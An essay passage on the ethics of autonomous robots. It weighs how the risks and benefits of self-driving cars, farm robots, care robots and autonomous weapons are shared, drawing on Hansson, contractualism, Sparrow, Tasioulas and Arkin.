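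It is easy to make the same mistake with cheaper rides. If the company cuts fares by $10,000, passengers gain $10,000 and its profit falls by $10,000, so the total stays the same unless people take more rides. Unemployment benefits would likewise shift part of the drivers' loss to taxpayers. Safety can also be counted twice, because a company with fewer crashes pays less for insurance. If the $30,000 already includes that saving, the only safety benefit left to add is the avoided harm that insurance would not have covered.

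## Sharing benefits and risks fairly

The invented ledger for a self-driving taxi showed a gain of $5,500 a year, although the drivers in it lost $40,000. Anyone who calls that a good result assumes that a larger total is enough. There are three common standards for judging a change that helps some people and hurts others:

- Greatest total benefit: gains minus losses, added up over everybody, come to more than under any alternative.
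- Kaldor–Hicks, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks: the winners gain so much that they could compensate the losers in full and still be better off. They need not actually pay.
- Pareto, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto: somebody gains and nobody is worse off.

The taxi narrowly passes the Kaldor–Hicks test because the company and the people who avoid crashes together gain $45,500, slightly more than the drivers lose. It fails the Pareto test unless somebody compensates the drivers.

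### A city with fewer road deaths and more dead pedestrians

Suppose a city of a million people has 100 road deaths a year, 60 among car occupants and 40 among people outside cars, such as pedestrians and cyclists. Self-driving cars bring these figures to 20 and 50. Suppose also that 600,000 residents always travel by car and 400,000 never do. (All these figures are invented. Waymo's record on city streets shows no such shift, since its cars injured far fewer pedestrians than human drivers would have.)

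| | Car occupants | People outside cars | Whole city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year before | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Deaths a year after | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Each person's yearly risk before | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Each person's yearly risk after | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 8,000 | About 1 in 14,000 |

By total benefit, the cars are better than human drivers, because 30 fewer people die.

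The Kaldor–Hicks test requires putting a price on risk. If residents value small changes in risk at $5 million per expected death, car users gain $200 million a year ($333 each) and the others lose $50 million ($125 each). The cars pass the test because the winners could easily compensate the losers. But measuring risks in money can make risks to poor people count for less, because people who are short of money will often accept a risk for a smaller payment.

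The cars fail the Pareto criterion because they expose every non-user to an extra risk of 1 in 40,000 a year. They would meet it if the city charged each user $83 and paid each non-user $125, provided non-users regard $125 as enough compensation.

Most people in a real city both ride and walk. Let *c* be how much someone travels by car and *w* how much time she spends near traffic on foot or by bicycle, each as a multiple of the city's average. If her habits stay the same, her yearly risk of death changes by

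*10w − 40c* per million

She is safer if *c* is more than a quarter of *w*. If that holds for everybody, the cars pass the Pareto test, judged by the risks people face beforehand, even though ten more people outside cars die each year. The people made less safe would be those who rarely ride, and a count of deaths doesn't show how many of them there are.

The philosopher Patrick Lin finds something troubling even in a change that makes everyone safer, because some of the people killed would otherwise have lived. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, 2014) replies that what matters is each person's risk when the decision is made, which is also how the German rule on offsetting victims can be reconciled with a positive balance of risks. Seat belts and glued-in windscreens occasionally kill someone too, and nobody thinks that they sacrifice a minority.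 This reply does not resolve the problem of the city with two separate groups, and Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin say that an increase in one group's risk could be "a major ethical problem".

### Hansson's fair exchange of risks

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, rejects the usual rule of risk analysis, that a risk is acceptable if the total benefits outweigh the total risks. He gives the example of a polluting factory whose economic benefits to Sweden outweigh the harm to health. The rule doesn't take into account that the neighbours bear all of the harm and receive only a small share of the benefits.

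Hansson starts instead from a right not to be put at risk by other people, and asks when other considerations can override it. Requiring every risk to benefit the person exposed to it would be too strict, because she could then stop all traffic on the grounds that strangers' car journeys don't benefit her. But if she may drive too, she and the strangers exchange similar risks and all benefit. People can also exchange different kinds of risk. Someone might live near a factory whose product she never uses, while people elsewhere live near a factory that makes something she does use.

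Such a system could still be unjust. Hansson imagines a society in which one class lives safely while another does all the dangerous work and ends up only slightly better off than it would be outside society. He therefore adds that a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to her advantage.

In the invented city, this exchange does not work for a woman who never travels by car. The city would have to offer her something else, such as safer crossings or better buses. On Hansson's view, she is also entitled to a reason why *she* should bear the risk, so the city must do more than show that the risk is worth taking.

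Hansson calls his criterion preliminary, and it leaves open what the woman's advantage is measured against. Almost any technology would pass if the baseline were life outside society, but many useful ones would fail if it were the same city without the technology. It is also unclear how much belongs to the system, so a carmaker could count everything the woman gains from the modern economy. The fairest comparison is probably between the city as it is and the city with self-driving cars and any compensating measures, since that is the choice the council faces.

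### Whether each person could reasonably object

Contractualism, a moral theory developed by the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, also requires a justification to each person. An action is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Endörfer (2025) explains in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that contractualists compare the strongest individual complaint on each side and do not add complaints together. It would be wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people slight discomfort, because none of the ten million has a complaint remotely as strong as his.

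When the harm is only a risk, contractualists disagree about when to compare people's complaints. On the *ex ante* view, they should compare them before anyone knows the outcome, and discount each harm by how unlikely it is. A pedestrian in the invented city can then complain of an extra risk of 1 in 40,000. If the city banned the cars, a car user could complain that his risk was 1 in 15,000 higher than it would be with them. The car user's complaint is stronger, so the pedestrian cannot reasonably object to the cars.

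On the *ex post* view, contractualists should consider the complaints people will have after the expected harm happens. If the cars are allowed, someone outside a car who would otherwise have lived will almost certainly die, and her complaint is against death, not against a small chance of it. But a ban would also leave someone in a car to die. The strongest complaints on the two sides are equal, so contractualists need a further reason to choose, perhaps the number of people on each side.

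The ex post view is much stricter when the benefit is convenience. Endörfer discusses air travel, assuming that falling debris will occasionally maim someone who never flies. Losing an arm is worse than missing a holiday, so the ex post view seems to forbid flying, a conclusion few people accept. A delivery robot that saved its customers a walk to the shop but occasionally broke a pedestrian's hip would raise the same problem.

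The ex ante view has the opposite weakness, since it can permit a harm merely because nobody knows who the victim will be. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, imagines a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is weak. He will either shoot dead the hostage in the weak box or disfigure the other 25, who would still have good lives. If everyone can see who is in the weak box, contractualists should save her. If the glass is painted so that nobody can see, each hostage has a better prospect under the shooting, so the ex ante view favours it. Rüger cannot see why painting the glass should make a moral difference.

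A robot maker could exploit this by not investigating who faces more risk. In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethical Tension Between Occupant and Non-Occupant Safety*, Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2019) raise the possibility that cars detect some skin tones more easily than others. Until somebody tests for this, every pedestrian appears to face the same risk. Johann Frick, whose version of the ex ante view Rüger attacks, would excuse ignorance where finding out is very expensive. That excuse doesn't apply here, because checking how well a car detects different people is cheap compared with developing the car.

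### The lives that refusal would cost

A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, would object that putting fairness first leads to more deaths. If the invented city bans the cars to protect people outside them, 30 more of its residents die each year. Those residents had no more choice about the ban than the pedestrians had about the cars. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin note that reducing deaths on American roads by even 5% would save hundreds of people a year.

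This reply is strong, and Hansson grants part of it. If regulators expect 400 road deaths a year with optional seat belts and 300 with compulsory ones, about 100 more people will die each year if belts stay optional. He accepts that there is a case for minimising expected harm consistently across many decisions about car safety. This looks a lot like a fair exchange of risks when different people lose each time, because nearly everybody gains in the long run, but not when pedestrians lose every time.

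Hansson's most difficult example is a gas leak at a chemical factory. A repairman can stop it but has a 90% chance of dying. Otherwise the factory must release the gas, which exposes each of 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. Releasing the gas would kill ten people on average, but Hansson thinks a rational person might still refuse to send the repairman. Someone who agrees with him could still allow the cars, because an extra risk of 1 in 40,000 is far smaller than a 90% chance of death.

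A city often has options besides allowing the cars as they are or banning them. Suppose slower driving near pedestrians would change the deaths to 25 in cars and 40 outside, for a total of 65 instead of 70. No group would be worse off than it was with human drivers, so a consequentialist and Hansson could both support the change. They would disagree if the slower cars led to 35 deaths inside and 40 outside, because protecting pedestrians would then add five deaths overall. Some people would accept that increase and others wouldn't, but a city should find out whether total deaths would rise before it argues about the principle.

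### Winners and losers from farm robots

Milking robots provide the best evidence about autonomous machines on farms, because farmers have used them on a large scale. Ayris and Rose (2023), in *Social and ethical considerations for agricultural robotics*, review research in which farmers reported more flexible lives, higher profits and healthier animals. Working conditions improved, including for workers with disabilities. But some farmers felt overwhelmed by the data, and where the robots became widespread, smaller farms closed and the industry moved towards fewer, larger ones.

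The robots could plausibly have contributed to the closures, although the closures alone don't prove it, since small dairy farms were under pressure anyway. A $150,000 robot that can milk 60 cows costs $2,500 per cow on a farm with 60 cows and $5,000 per cow on a farm with 30. (These figures are also invented.) The larger farm can therefore afford to sell its milk for less. The smaller farmer can end up worse off without ever buying a robot, so a survey of satisfied owners would miss him.

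In *Responsible development of autonomous robotics in agriculture*, Rose, Lyon and colleagues note that farm workers could also lose their jobs, and that organic farmers may also lose out if robots designed for precise fertilising don't suit their methods. But robots could also take over dangerous tasks, fill vacancies and keep some unprofitable farms going. Most of these effects are still forecasts, because few field robots work at scale.

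The people most likely to lose from farm robots have had little say in their development. Rose and colleagues found that developers mostly consulted farmers and workers about technical matters, such as how easy a robot was to use, though one study asked fruit pickers about their job security. Ayris and Rose add that workers on precarious contracts may not dare to speak honestly in front of their employers. *A Brave New World* (Ayris, Jackman and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers in Britain regularly talk to farmers and agricultural companies but seldom to the wider public, and that the British press tends to present farm robots as promising and inevitable. A developer who wants to know whether the robots are fair should probably talk to pickers without their employers present and pay them for their time.

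### Testing robots among people who never agreed

Elaine Herzberg was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe in 2018 when an Uber test car hit and killed her. She had not agreed to take part in a test. Borenstein and colleagues quote the preliminary findings of the official investigation. The car's software determined 1.3 seconds before the impact that it needed to brake hard, but Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control to avoid erratic behaviour. The company relied on the operator to step in, but the system wasn't designed to alert the operator. An alert might have come too late to help, but braking could at least have slowed the car.

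Asking everyone on the street for consent isn't workable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) points out that each resident could then veto anyone who wanted to drive in her town, including human drivers. Reed Mobility's *Ethical Roads* (2023) instead describes a proposal for collective consent, in which affected communities would have some input into how the cars behave. That is an improvement, but it doesn't protect minorities. In the invented city, the 600,000 car users could outvote the 400,000 people whose risk goes up.

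Borenstein and colleagues consider a more direct safeguard, requiring developers to demonstrate that their cars make people outside them safer. In 2019 they knew of no proposed law that specified what developers would have to show. Injury rates for pedestrians and cyclists would be a reasonable start, and Waymo already publishes them. A test of total harm could miss a shift like the one in the invented city, but a separate requirement for people outside the cars would catch it.

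A trial also differs from a taxi service in who benefits. The residents of a test area bear the risk of an unfinished machine, while most of the benefit goes to the company and to later passengers, who may live elsewhere. In Hansson's terms, the city should get something in return, such as early access to the service or money for safer streets. The city should also insist that the company remove any risk that is cheap to remove, because residents can hardly benefit from a risk that serves no purpose.

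Companies have some reason to favour their passengers. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* observes that every manoeuvre in ordinary traffic redistributes risk. A car that moves away from a lorry and closer to a cyclist, for example, makes its passenger safer and the cyclist less safe. A Mercedes-Benz manager once said that if a car can be sure of saving only one person, it should "save the one in the car". Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, argues instead that when a crash is unavoidable, the passenger should by default bear a higher risk than an innocent outsider, because the passenger chose an activity that endangers others. He makes an exception for outsiders who caused the danger by behaving recklessly.

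Kauppinen's default seems right where the risks are similar, but *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) gives a reason to doubt that firms will adopt such limits voluntarily. Firms respond to their paying customers, who don't include pedestrians. A regulator would have to impose the limits on all firms, so that none lost sales by following them.

Burdens can also shift onto cyclists without a collision. One proposal would have cyclists carry electronic devices that help cars detect them. Cyclists would have to buy and maintain the devices and give up some privacy. If designers came to rely on the devices, a cyclist who forgot hers might be in more danger than before. The comparison should include these burdens on cyclists even if injuries fall.

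### Who can afford the benefit

A robot on a public street exposes both rich and poor people to its risks from the first day, but its benefits usually go first to people who can pay. Early buyers help bring prices down, which is a fair defence of expensive first models, but a weaker one when other people bear the risk in the meantime. A company that promises independence for disabled or old people should therefore say what the service will cost and how many of them could afford it.

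Traffic may also become segregated by income if passengers can buy faster passage, as Hansson, Belin and Lundgren (2021) warn in *Self-Driving Vehicles*. Borenstein and colleagues suggest putting more effort into automated public transport, which might improve safety at lower cost. It would also directly benefit many people who never travel by car.

Promised benefits to poorer countries need the same scrutiny. Kauppinen cites an optimistic estimate that self-driving cars could save over a million lives a year worldwide. Most road deaths happen in low- and middle-income countries, so the estimate depends on the cars becoming affordable and working on local roads there. The cars' success in Phoenix doesn't show that they will do either. The drones that deliver blood in Rwanda are better evidence that robots can help a poor country, because researchers measured their results there.

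Farm robots could easily leave people in poorer countries worse off. Ayris and Rose point out that many parts of the developing world have no shortage of rural labour, so robots threaten livelihoods there more than in countries where farmers can't find workers. Many farmers there also lack mobile coverage or can't afford the data. Robots used abroad could also reduce incomes in poorer countries. The World Bank's *The Future of Work in Agriculture* describes robots as an alternative to migrant workers in countries hostile to immigration, and migrants who lose harvest work can't send those wages home.

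### Whether the losers get paid

The Kaldor–Hicks criterion requires only that compensation be possible, so the losers may receive nothing. The mechanical tomato harvester, introduced in California in 1962, wasn't an autonomous robot, but it replaced pickers, as robot makers now hope to do. *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare* (Schmitz and Seckler, 1970) estimated the gross return to society at around 1,000% of research and development spending. The net return would have been very good even if the displaced pickers had received their lost wages. They received no compensation, and because they were unorganised, they had not demanded any.

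The total damage to workers is uncertain. Choices' *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce* notes that the harvester also increased demand for workers in processing plants, and that consumers gained from cheaper tomatoes. But new jobs in processing plants compensate only the pickers who get them.

The United Farm Workers union later asked California to suspend research that displaced labour until the state had studied the effects and arranged compensation, according to Science for the People's *No Hands Touch the Land*. A vice-president of the University of California admitted that none of its 1,500 agricultural scientists was analysing the impact of the university's research. In 1979 opponents sued the university for using public money to develop the harvester.

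The tomato pickers' case involves only one machine, so it can't show how often people who lose out to automation go uncompensated, and nobody seems to have promised the pickers anything. There is even less evidence on whether promises of compensation are kept, but the survey of executives who praised retraining and rarely paid for it is discouraging. A prudent judge of a robot project would count compensation only if a contract, fund or law already provides it.

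Another problem with retraining is that someone has to predict who will need it. *Can U.S. Farm Workers Be Replaced by Machines?* (Martin, 2024) describes a 1970 study for the US Department of Labor that concluded farms would need no seasonal workers within a decade and urged the government to train them for other jobs. More than fifty years later, Martin was still asking whether machines could replace farm workers. Income support that starts when someone loses work doesn't depend on such forecasts, and it also helps people who are too old to start a new career.

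Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin propose a tax or compulsory insurance for users of self-driving cars to cover injuries. They argue that users, though not blameworthy, should share the costs of a practice that endangers others because they take part in it. The charge could depend partly on mileage, which would also give people a reason to drive less, unlike a charge per car.

Such a fund has to decide whether to compensate people for being exposed to a risk or for being harmed. Endörfer argues that the ex ante view can justify only compensation discounted by how unlikely the harm was. His example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to falling debris. Ten million people face the same one-in-a-million lifetime risk. If an arm is worth $1 million, the discounted payment is $1 each. Paying everybody $1 costs the same $10 million as paying $1 million to each of the ten people expected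 to be hurt, but Jeb gets only $1 for his arm. Endörfer reasonably finds this callous.

Paying the victims is harder when nobody can identify them. In the invented city, ten of the 50 deaths outside cars are additional, but no investigator could say which ten. Hansson describes the same problem with a chemical that raises the rate of leukaemia from 1% to 1.5%, where researchers can detect the extra cases statistically but can't tell which patients they are. The city would have to compensate all 50 families. Paying each $5 million would cost $250 million, more than the car users' entire gain of $200 million. The city could instead split the $50 million for the ten extra deaths among all 50 families, giving each $1 million, and spend part of the remaining gain on preventing such deaths.

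Shared ownership would give people a return without requiring them to prove a loss. Several small farms could buy a weeding robot together and move it between their fields, as long as they don't all need it in the same week. That wouldn't work as well for a milking robot, because it stays in one place and the cows need it every day. Where public money pays for the research, as it did for the tomato harvester, the state could charge a royalty on each machine and pay it into a fund for displaced workers. Such a fund would have given the tomato pickers a claim from the first sale, with or without a union.

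## Objections that a larger benefit does not answer

Compensation can help people who lose income or bear extra risk because of a robot. Some critics grant that the robot would do its job well and that people would share the gains fairly, but they think using it would be wrong even if nobody lost income or bore extra risk. They dispute the last premise of the argument from benefit, that the robot wrongs nobody in a way that benefit cannot excuse.

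An objection of this sort may be absolute, so that no benefit could justify the robot. It may be serious but limited, so that a large enough benefit would outweigh it. Or it may be a prediction of harm expressed in moral language, which evidence could settle. One way to tell these apart is to ask the critic whether she would still object if the harm never happened and, if so, whether any number of lives saved would change her mind.

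In the comparison between a robot and its best alternative, a predicted harm belongs in *H*. An objection that benefit can outweigh adds a further cost, *W*:

*pB − H − W > B′ − H′*

People don't have to measure *W* in money or lives, as long as they can judge that some benefits exceed it and others don't. The formula doesn't cover absolute objections, which no benefit can outweigh.

### Results and the human factor

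In *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Tasioulas distinguishes a machine's functionality from its inherent significance. A functional machine achieves a worthwhile goal reliably and efficiently, without violating moral norms as it works. Inherent significance concerns what it means to give the task to a machine instead of a person, even if the machine does it equally well.

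One of Tasioulas's examples is a plumber in his forties who told the *Guardian* that never getting through to an employer was "a bit dehumanising". Even if the software that rejects him is as accurate and fair as the average recruiter, Tasioulas finds it troubling that no human reads the application. Criminal sentencing is a more serious case. Where several sentences would be reasonable, a judge can choose the most lenient out of mercy, which Tasioulas describes as a kind of gift from one person to another. A machine that chose the same sentence would not be showing mercy.

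Tasioulas defends this view against the charge of nostalgia by arguing that decisions about someone's life or liberty should come from an agent who can understand that person's situation and answer for the reasons. But he doesn't think human involvement is decisive in every task. In cancer diagnosis it may not matter at all compared with accuracy, whereas in sentencing it may be worth keeping even if the sentences are slightly less sound. An old woman who needs help with bathing may prefer a robot because it spares her embarrassment. *W* therefore varies with the task and can be zero or negative. An employer could also reduce *W* cheaply, for example by having people read a random sample of the applications.

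### A happy nursing home without carers

Robert and Linda Sparrow published the best-known objection to care robots in 2006. They imagined a home where robots wash, feed, monitor and entertain the residents, who never need to talk to anyone except one another, their families and community workers. The Sparrows considered this clearly dystopian.

Sparrow (2015), in *Robots in aged care*, imagines a care home whose residents are happy, which makes his objection harder to defend. The home is a windowless building between two factories. Beds turn the residents, self-driving wheelchairs take them to the dining hall, and a machine like a cross between an octopus and a car wash bathes them. Medical staff in an Indian call centre treat them remotely. The residents laugh and chat with robot companions, and nobody from outside has entered the building for five years.

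Sparrow argues that neither happiness nor getting what one wants can be the only measure of a good life. Keeping people in bliss on morphine drips would be a terrible way to care for them, and people in miserable conditions learn to want less. He therefore judges a life by a list of goods, such as health, friendship and freedom from pain. Two goods on his list, recognition and respect, depend on other people. Recognition means social relations that acknowledge someone as a particular, valued member of a community, which an insult denies. Respect means giving someone's aims the same weight as anyone else's, which an assault fails to do. Sparrow thinks a robot can only appear to provide these goods because it has no inner life. Residents cared for only by robots would therefore lack both, whether or not they noticed, and he suspects that only those deluded about their situation would be happy.

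A survey of residents' wellbeing could not refute Sparrow's objection, because he grants that they feel fine. But a robot that greatly improves someone's health could still leave her better off overall, because health and freedom from pain are on the same list as recognition. Much of the example's force also comes from there being no staff at all. A resident still has recognition if a robot lifts her while a carer she knows talks to her.

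The objection therefore depends largely on whether robots will replace carers, and Sparrow predicts that they will. Care homes are under pressure to cut costs, and he says that for-profit providers in Australia have a record of cutting services to the legal minimum. He thinks it naive to expect them to spend what robots save them on more human contact. He also points out that governments promote care robots as a solution to the shortage of carers, which robots can relieve only by doing carers' work.

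Japanese nursing homes with robots have employed more carers, not fewer, which so far counts against Sparrow's prediction. But those homes were short of staff, and many had subsidies. A cheaper robot might lead homes to employ fewer carers in a country where carers are easier to find and dismiss.

Defenders of care robots reply that some old people would choose them, and that honouring the choice shows respect. Sparrow accepts that this has some force, but answers that people choose from what is available. A woman whose only alternative to a robot is no help will take the robot, and may come to like it, but this doesn't excuse a government that could have paid for a carer. He adds that engineers and companies decide which activities a robot supports, so isolated old people may end up living by other people's priorities. These are good reasons to give old people more options and a say in the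 design, but not to withhold a robot from someone who wants one now.

### Comfort that rests on a false belief

Susan and Michael Anderson object to fooling vulnerable people even if it makes them happier. Unlike Sparrow's, their objection concerns what designers and staff do to a resident as well as what she lacks. The systematic review *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2026) finds that the literature has not resolved whether benefits such as lower stress can justify fooling people.

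Someone who rejects all deception of vulnerable people would rule out a robot that residents mistake for a living thing, however much it helped. To be consistent, she would also have to stop a carer from telling a frightened widow that her husband is at work. Most people would probably allow that lie occasionally, out of kindness, which suggests that they consider deception seriously wrong but sometimes justified.

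If so, it matters whether the comfort depends on the deception. The largest PARO trial found no detectable difference in agitation between residents given a working seal and those given a switched-off one, so a home that wants to calm people may not need the more convincing illusion. It is also unclear how many residents are deceived. The German Ethics Council's *Robotics for Good Care* (2020) mentions a study in which people with advanced dementia watched a robot dog and talked to it but hesitated to touch it, so they may not have simply mistaken it for a pet. Researchers could narrow the dispute by finding out what residents believe, as well as how they feel.

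### Privacy, liberty and everyday tasks

Noel Sharkey and Amanda Sharkey, who work on robotics and its ethics, are more concerned with old people's rights. The German Ethics Council reports their warning that care robots could restrict people's privacy and liberty, and could deceive or infantilise them. A robot might film a man in his bathroom, or block his front door because he might fall outside. He may be safer, but he has good grounds to object, and saving the care home money would not answer his objection.

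He could also agree to the camera, because he values staying in his own flat more than his privacy. The objection is therefore not absolute, but a larger benefit alone doesn't answer it, since it is up to him and not his care manager to decide whether the benefit is worth the loss of privacy. This is harder when a person cannot decide. In such cases, the council recommends that relatives, nurses and doctors work out what the person would have wanted. The Sharkeys also recognise that a robot with no interests of its own may sometimes intrude less than a human carer.

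Preferences vary too much for a manager to assume consent. In a German survey that the council cites, three quarters of respondents approved of a robot that reminds people to take medicine, eat or drink, and 65% approved of one that helps them up after a fall, but only half approved of one that helps them use the toilet. Tasioulas's point about embarrassment evidently holds for only some people.

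The Sharkeys also object to handing over the "dull and dirty" parts of care, such as cleaning and lifting. Like Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, they think these tasks help build trust. This is mostly a claim about harm, and a care home could check it by recording how long residents spend with staff before and after a lifting robot arrives, and by asking residents and staff whether their relationship has changed.

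### What carers lose when they stop caring

The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2011) argues that people develop important virtues by caring for others, so a society that left care to robots would deprive would-be carers of that opportunity and of the benefits of contact with old people. Other writers call this loss moral de-skilling. A son who never has to help his frail father might become less patient, or less able to see what someone else needs.

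*Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability* (Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues, 2021) explains the political theorist Joan Tronto's account of care, which helps to show which tasks matter here. Tronto divides care into noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work, and seeing how the other person responds. She later added a fifth phase, in which citizens care together and trust one another. If a robot lifts the father, it does part of the work, but the son can still notice that his father wants to get up and can still check whether the lift hurt him. A monitoring robot that decides when the father needs help takes over the noticing. This is probably worse for the son's moral skills, even though it saves him less effort.

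Vallor's worry is partly a prediction, and there is little evidence either way. Researchers could follow families with and without robots and compare how they treat other dependent people. A carer probably learns little about compassion from the fortieth lift of a shift, and exhaustion may well make people less kind. Even if the loss is real, it can hardly override every other consideration. Leaving an old man in bed so that his son can become more patient would use the father for the son's moral education. The objection is a better reason to give families time to care than to deny them equipment.

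### Danaher's replies

The philosopher John Danaher examines the case against care robots in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He reconstructs an argument by another philosopher, Mark Coeckelbergh, who lists ten features of good care. Some, such as improving health and following professional codes, pose no special problem for robots. Danaher sets aside the requirement of human contact because it would exclude robots by definition. The serious difficulties are that good care involves emotional relationships, includes friends and family, is sometimes meaningful to the carer, and depends on practical skill. Coeckelbergh thinks a robot that seems to take over the carer's role will raise expectations it cannot meet.

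Danaher makes three replies:

- A robot could in principle be a person with a mental life of its own. He accepts that this is only a conceptual possibility for now.
- We know other people's minds only through their behaviour, so a robot that behaved exactly like a good carer could fill the same role.
- In many cases robots will complement human relationships and not undermine them.

The appeal to behaviour is the most contentious. When we infer that a nurse feels sympathy, we also know that she is a human much like us, whereas a company may have designed a robot's sympathetic voice to prompt that inference. Danaher doubts that robots will match human carers' behaviour in the near future. His reply that robots can complement carers is stronger, because it works even if robots have no feelings. Coeckelbergh himself accepts that robots might improve care if they remain tools.

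He also objects that robots continue a process in which hospitals and homes organise care like an assembly line, treating carers as parts of a machine and patients as objects. Danaher answers that if the work has become so mechanical, giving it to machines might free the workers, but he admits that this does nothing for the patients. A patient used to a hurried, impersonal ten-minute bath from a carer may find the same bath from a robot no worse, but neither is good care.

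Other defenders judge robots by how they affect people's capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do and be. This approach comes from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. A robot that lets a disabled woman get up when she likes and go out to see friends gives her real freedoms, although it cannot recognise her as a person. Nussbaum's list of capabilities also includes affiliation with other people, so the approach doesn't simply favour robots. If the same robot led her care home to cut staff visits, she might gain mobility and lose company. A capability-based assessment would count both, so it would allow the benefit to outweigh the loss of human contact.

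Human care is also often poor. Sparrow himself describes care homes today where low wages and too few staff leave carers stressed and sometimes rude. Tasioulas says it would be perverse to deny people a robot's help for the sake of ideal human care they are unlikely ever to get. This reply is convincing for a resident choosing now, but much less so from a government that sets the pay and staffing of care homes, because it could use bad care as an excuse to buy robots when it has the power to improve that care.

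### What the literature names, and the German conditions

Leineweber and colleagues analysed 248 publications on social robots in the care of older people, found through a search in early 2023. They sorted the ethical points into opportunities, hazards and unsettled questions, separately for care recipients, care providers and society. For society they found four opportunities and 13 hazards, which the table below groups by subject.

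| Group | What the literature names |
|---|---|
| Opportunities | Helping the state to provide care for everyone; reducing discrimination; promoting desired behaviour; economic development |
| Hazards in how society introduces robots | Too little knowledge or debate; misguided design or regulation; barriers that keep useful robots out; inefficient use; gaps in responsibility |
| Hazards of harm and unfairness | Unfair distribution of benefits and burdens; discrimination; environmental and social costs; robots gaining dangerous power |
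| Hazards to relationships and ideas | Changed understanding of care; changed understanding of being human; weaker social ties; moral de-skilling |

Leineweber and colleagues identify thirteen categories of hazard and four of opportunity. These counts don't show how strong the case against robots is, because they don't measure how likely or serious each one is, and one of the hazards is that people will fail to use beneficial robots. The researchers did not assess the quality of the publications or weigh the points against one another, and they warn that many of the claims lack empirical support.

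Most of the hazards to society are either predictions or faults that good policy could correct. The clearest exception is a change in how people understand what it is to be human, because people could agree on every fact about the change and still disagree about whether it was bad. According to the review, many publications credit social robots with saving time on tasks such as carrying objects or disinfecting door handles. Simpler machines could do these jobs without raising the question of deception.

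The German Ethics Council answers several of the objections with conditions for using robots in care:

- Robots complement human care and do not replace it.
- They promote the well-being of the person receiving care, or at least do not compromise it.
- That person, where able, makes the final decision and knows the alternatives and what would follow from refusing.
- Nobody uses robots to deceive or manipulate people.
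- Paying for robots does not take necessary money from other care or from efforts to improve carers' jobs.
- Evidence shows that a robot improves care before it becomes standard, and it is always clear who is responsible for it.

These conditions would rule out Sparrow's windowless home, however happy its residents, but would allow a lifting robot that a resident accepts and that leaves carers more time for her. The council also wants care guidelines to specify which activities should stay free of robots, though it doesn't list them.

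The council's requirement that robots must not replace carers conflicts with the usual reason for buying them, which is a shortage of staff. Germany had about 3.4 million people in need of care in 2017, and the council expects the country's shortage of nursing staff to get worse. If robots only complement carers, they may improve care without reducing the shortage much. A ministry that accepts the council's conditions should therefore not count on robots to fill all its vacancies. It could still let robots take over particular tasks, as the council allows, provided residents don't lose human contact.

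### Arkin's case for autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. The usual military arguments for such weapons are speed and fewer casualties on one's own side, but the American roboticist Ronald Arkin defends them on humanitarian grounds. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge. A robot has none of these emotions and doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is surer of its target. Arkin argues that robots with good sensors and software that blocks unlawful attacks could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, and so save civilians. He doesn't claim that existing weapons can do this, and he has supported a moratorium until they can.

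His argument works only if the software can apply the law. Soldiers have to distinguish fighters from civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Recognising a tank in a desert is feasible, but it is much harder to tell a fighter from a farmer with a rifle, or to notice that a wounded man is trying to surrender. Judging what counts as excessive is harder still, because it requires weighing lives against the value of a bridge or a hill. Tasioulas calls turning such rules into algorithms a daunting task. Pirni and colleagues describe a proposed system for telling lawful from unlawful actions in war, but object that robots may apply general rules too literally in unforeseen situations. The premise is therefore most plausible for weapons that attack only military equipment in places without civilians, but using robots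 there would also do the least to save civilian lives.

The argument also depends on a fair comparison. Arkin compares robots with soldiers in danger, but the operator of a remote-controlled weapon is in no danger either and can also wait before firing. Software that blocks unlawful attacks could be fitted to that weapon too, with the operator still choosing the targets. The remaining advantages of autonomy are mainly speed and the ability to work when an enemy jams the radio link, which matter a great deal to armies but benefit civilians much less.

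Finally, fewer deaths per attack may not mean fewer deaths overall. In an invented example, an army makes 100 attacks that kill an average of 0.5 civilians each, or 50 in total. If autonomous weapons reduce the average to 0.3, the same number of attacks kills 30. But if the weapons are so cheap and easy to use that the army makes 200 attacks, 60 civilians die. The weapons could still save lives overall if the extra attacks shorten the war.

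Autonomous weapons have no public record comparable to Waymo's crash data. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, armed drones that can strike targets independently have been used in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread. The benefit Arkin describes is therefore still a forecast, and it is unusually hard to check because armies keep their records secret and enemies try to fool the machines.

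### Dignity

Many opponents would reject autonomous weapons even if Arkin's forecast came true. A UNESCO report that Tasioulas discusses says that machines should not make life-or-death decisions about humans, because delegating the decision to kill is an affront to human dignity. When the UN and the Red Cross appealed for new rules in August 2026, The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quoted a warning that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", which suggests an absolute objection.

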